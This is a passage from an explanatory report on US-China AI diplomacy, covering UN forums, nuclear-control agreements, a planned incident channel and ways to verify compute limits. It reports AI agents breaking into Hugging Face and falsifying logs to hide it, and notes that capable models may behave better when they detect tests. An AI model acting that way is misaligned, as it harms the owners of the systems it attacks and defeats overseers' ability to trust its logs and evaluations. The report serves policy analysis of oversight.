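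That report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and open to all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador called the UN the "main channel" and said countries should be free to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. The argument for free choice also supports letting countries buy Chinese AI. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, so China's emphasis suited most of its audience. Two weeks later, Beijing launched its own governance organization in Shanghai.

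The United States did not stay isolated at the UN. In November 2026 a committee approved a Russian resolution on the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China voted for it, while the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada joined the United States in voting against it, some of them mainly over procedure. Many of these governments had supported the panel in February, so their votes probably reflect distrust of Russia's text more than a change of mind about shared science.

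The climate record gives reason to expect only modest results from such panels. The IPCC had published two full assessments before the Senate voted 95 to 0, and Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel in January 2026. In the models of AI racing, a government that thinks the risk is small can start a race that a more cautious rival feels bound to join. A scientific assessment that both trusted could still narrow their disagreement about the risk, but only if both took part.

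### Speed, measurement and competition

Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. They can also detect some cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model in this way. Tran (2026) adds in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even developers only partly understand their systems.

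Climate damage also builds up over decades, so a country that discovers cheating usually has time to respond. The UN panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold during one six-year IPCC cycle. The ozone treaty is a better model here, because its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them six months later without a new treaty. For example, they brought forward to 1995 the deadline for developed countries to end CFC production. But at the panel's estimated rate, the length of tasks agents can complete would roughly double or triple in those six months.

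An agreement to limit AI would also need a way to relax the limits. The ban on CFCs can be permanent, but most proposals to limit AI are temporary, because stopping for good would mean giving up large benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties, including Montreal and Paris, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most provide only for a single country to leave. Finke proposes a fixed period, after which a new organization would decide when development could safely resume. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

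Competition has done as much for the climate as some treaties. Chinese companies make more than 80% of the world's solar panels, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s as those companies competed for customers with state support. The United States put tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012, but the competition still helped the climate because a cheap panel can replace coal whoever makes it. Competition in AI could help in a similar way if companies competed to sell models that hackers can't hijack, or software that catches AI agents misbehaving. Customers will pay for protection against their own losses, but they have much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Countries have a similar problem with emissions, because a country that cuts its own pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

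## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and whether it could be checked

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had put very little about AI in writing. They had said that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that officials would hold a dialogue on AI, and that they would set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders and ministers had described wider agreements in interviews and press conferences, but neither government had published the text of those agreements. No written agreement limited how fast either country could build AI.

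### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the departments of state and commerce. The Chinese officials came from six bodies, including the foreign ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Neither list includes a defence ministry.

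The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion had some basis, because Washington was already restricting China's access to chips. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

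The two governments did agree on one sentence, which affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and each government included it in its own account of the meeting. The sentence would allow AI to sift satellite warnings or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Press reports often describe it more broadly, as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

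The sentence required no change in American policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted a similar rule in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results of the talks modest. No later agreement on military AI has appeared in both governments' published accounts.

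### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The Trump administration held no official AI talks with China in its first year. After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Both governments worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

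Before the Beijing summit, the White House science office had accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, a Fudan University commentary recounts. By mid-September the two governments had made little progress in their dialogue, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced more written results. Each government published its own list, and both include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange of views by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Afterwards Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". According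 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up" to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the written and spoken records differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports, as Xi's own remark, that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, without details.

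No written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's wording leaves the rule unclear. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would require a person to approve a drone's choice of target, while the second would let a general approve an attack and leave the drones to choose their own targets. Both militaries have reasons to prefer the looser rule. Pete Hegseth had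 announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

### The word "superintelligence"

The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. Xinhua lists the same talks as the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

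When reporters asked about the name, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American wording and that everyone could seek a consensus as the technology developed, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The spokesperson politely avoided adopting the name. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" for Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. Trump said afterwards that Xi liked the term "super intelligence".

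The name could cause practical trouble because researchers use the word much more narrowly than the Trump administration does. A promise to report "SI incidents" might cover every serious failure of today's AI agents, or only those of much more advanced systems. Officials could keep both names if they agreed on a definition, but neither list of results includes one.

### What private talks contributed

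Some of the ideas that officials now use came up earlier in Track II dialogues, which are talks between scholars, former officials or other private citizens from rival states. The best known on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a list of red lines saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The group called for independent research on verification in Venice that September, and for red lines that outsiders could check in Shanghai in July 2025.

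The scientists produced specific language that diplomats could borrow, but they did not immediately persuade officials. Two months after the Beijing statement, the Chinese delegation in Geneva was still calling the danger academic. Xi's later insistence on human control is closer to the scientists' view, although he could have reached it by watching what AI agents did in 2026.

Other private talks have concentrated on economics. According to a consensus document from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), both delegations at an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy described AI as a core source of future competitiveness and agreed that it carries systemic risks no country can address alone. They also wanted senior experts to negotiate over tariffs and trade restrictions. These points were easier to agree on than red lines because they required neither country to stop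 doing anything.

### How an incident channel would work

According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House has given no start date for the incident channel, and it is unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

Each government would first have to know what its own companies' AI systems were doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But those reports go to a state emergency office, and the federal government would have to warn Beijing. Fifteen days is also much too long when an AI agent is spreading through another country's computers. Chinese network operators already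 have to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI system can fail dangerously without breaking into a computer system.

The two governments would then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggested notifying the other side when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese site in a similar way, Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to report it at once. Chan's might not have, because the harm was not comparable to a hospital shutdown.

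A low threshold would produce more warnings, but companies and intelligence agencies would resist it because each warning would reveal some information. A useful message might give the network addresses an agent was using, when its developer expected to shut it down, and an assurance that no government had ordered the attack. It would not need to include the model's weights or explain how the company trained it. The hardest information to share would be the security flaw the agent had exploited. Engineers in the other country would need to know about the flaw to fix it, but intelligence agencies often keep such flaws secret for their own use. Triolo thinks the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

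Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A government could falsely describe its own attack as an accident, so a warning would be more convincing if the other country's engineers could check it, for instance by watching the attack stop at the promised time.

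A working line also helps only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. Technical staff who already knew each other might be more willing to talk than ministers during a public quarrel.

### Whether a promise can be checked

David Sacks told Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". How far he is right depends on the promise. Outsiders could hardly check a rule that a person must approve every attack, because the same drone could fly with or without an operator, depending on its software. His objection applies most strongly to the military understanding that his own side announced two months later. It is much weaker against a limit on large data centres. Epoch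 AI's researchers had already used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site without China's help.

Some Chinese commentators distrust the United States in much the same way. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks would have to wait until Washington showed that its safety rules worked on American companies. American officials would find it hard to show this, because the federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements for testing models.

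*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many more gigawatts of data centres each may build. It borrows declared sites, an inventory of materials and visits at short notice from nuclear safeguards. Satellites can pick out a gigawatt site by its cooling equipment, power lines and heat, so checking this limit would reveal little that rivals can't already see. But satellites would be less likely to detect the same work spread across many smaller buildings, and they cannot show whether a large site is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

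An equal limit on power would also favor the United States. Because Nvidia's newest chips are more efficient than Huawei's, the United States could do as much computing with 10 gigawatts as China could with 25. A limit that covered only new construction would leave the large existing American advantage in place. Beijing would probably demand a higher allowance or better chips, and both sides would have to revise the limit as chips improved.

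The two governments could count chips instead. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. The plan would be weakest for chips already sold, because estimates of China's supply in 2026 differ by 1.8 million H100 equivalents, about 22 times the capacity of Horinger. Washington would also learn from a full register how many chips Huawei can make and who buys them, which would help it design tighter export controls. China would have little reason to open its factories while US export controls remained.

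On-site inspectors could go further and check what the chips are doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one method in a 2023 paper, "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (Chinchilla is an AI model). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

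Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register had done forbidden work, inspectors who checked 300 would find at least one offender about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the register listed 100,000 chips or several million. But they would miss any unregistered chips. Shavit's method is also meant for checking training, so it would be less useful against a government that ran thousands of copies of a finished model to do AI research. The training record could expose a company's data and methods, so inspectors would have to rerun the work in a secure facility that both sides trusted and report only whether the rules had been followed.

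In July 2025 Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues published the fullest technical survey so far, "Verifying International Agreements on AI". They described six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But they also found that many of the necessary technologies had not been built or thoroughly tested. Some of the methods that rely on people would also work better in the United States than in China, since a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would be taking a much greater risk than an American.

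Outside evaluators could examine the models themselves, which American companies have promised to allow since Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. They can find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen and whether a company follows its own safety rules. They can't test a model that a company hides from them, and a capable model may behave better when it detects a test. Evaluation would also reveal more to a rival than any other kind of check, because a team that measures how well a model attacks computer networks learns how to use it for such attacks. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI would admit Chinese evaluators or that a Chinese military laboratory would admit American ones.

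A more realistic start is for each country to test its own models by methods that both understand. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release. This would help each government judge the other's claims about its models, though it would not prove them.

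The faster a country could gain from cheating, the better the checks need to be. A secret data centre as large as Horinger would need 14 months to do the computing that Colossus 2, the largest American site, could do in one. If dangerous AI takes that much computing, inspectors could miss many small sites and still have time to catch a serious violation. If better software made such AI possible with much less computing, or if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that a few months of secret work could bring total victory, the same inspections would be too slow. Sacks is right that nobody could check a broad AI treaty today. That justifies developing the tools, but it is a weak reason to refuse narrower limits that satellites and chip records could already help to check.

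### Diplomacy inside the race

American officials now talk about both racing China and negotiating with it. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference where he announced joint guardrails (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were two very different matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres.

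Trump's position has softened, though. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". If that led to a binding rule for American companies, it would be a real change from his earlier claim that regulation helps China win. So far he has given no details, and he told other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

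Some people in China also see the diplomacy as part of the race. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). On that view, American interest in safety is a sign of weakness, and Chinese concessions would give away an advantage.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both governments reason to avoid limits. The agreements so far are consistent with this. A dialogue, a channel for accidents and a promise about nuclear weapons reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but none of them requires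 either country to build AI more slowly. For now, diplomacy coexists with the description of AI development as a race. That description would be losing influence if either government accepted a limit that slowed its AI development and let the other check its compliance.
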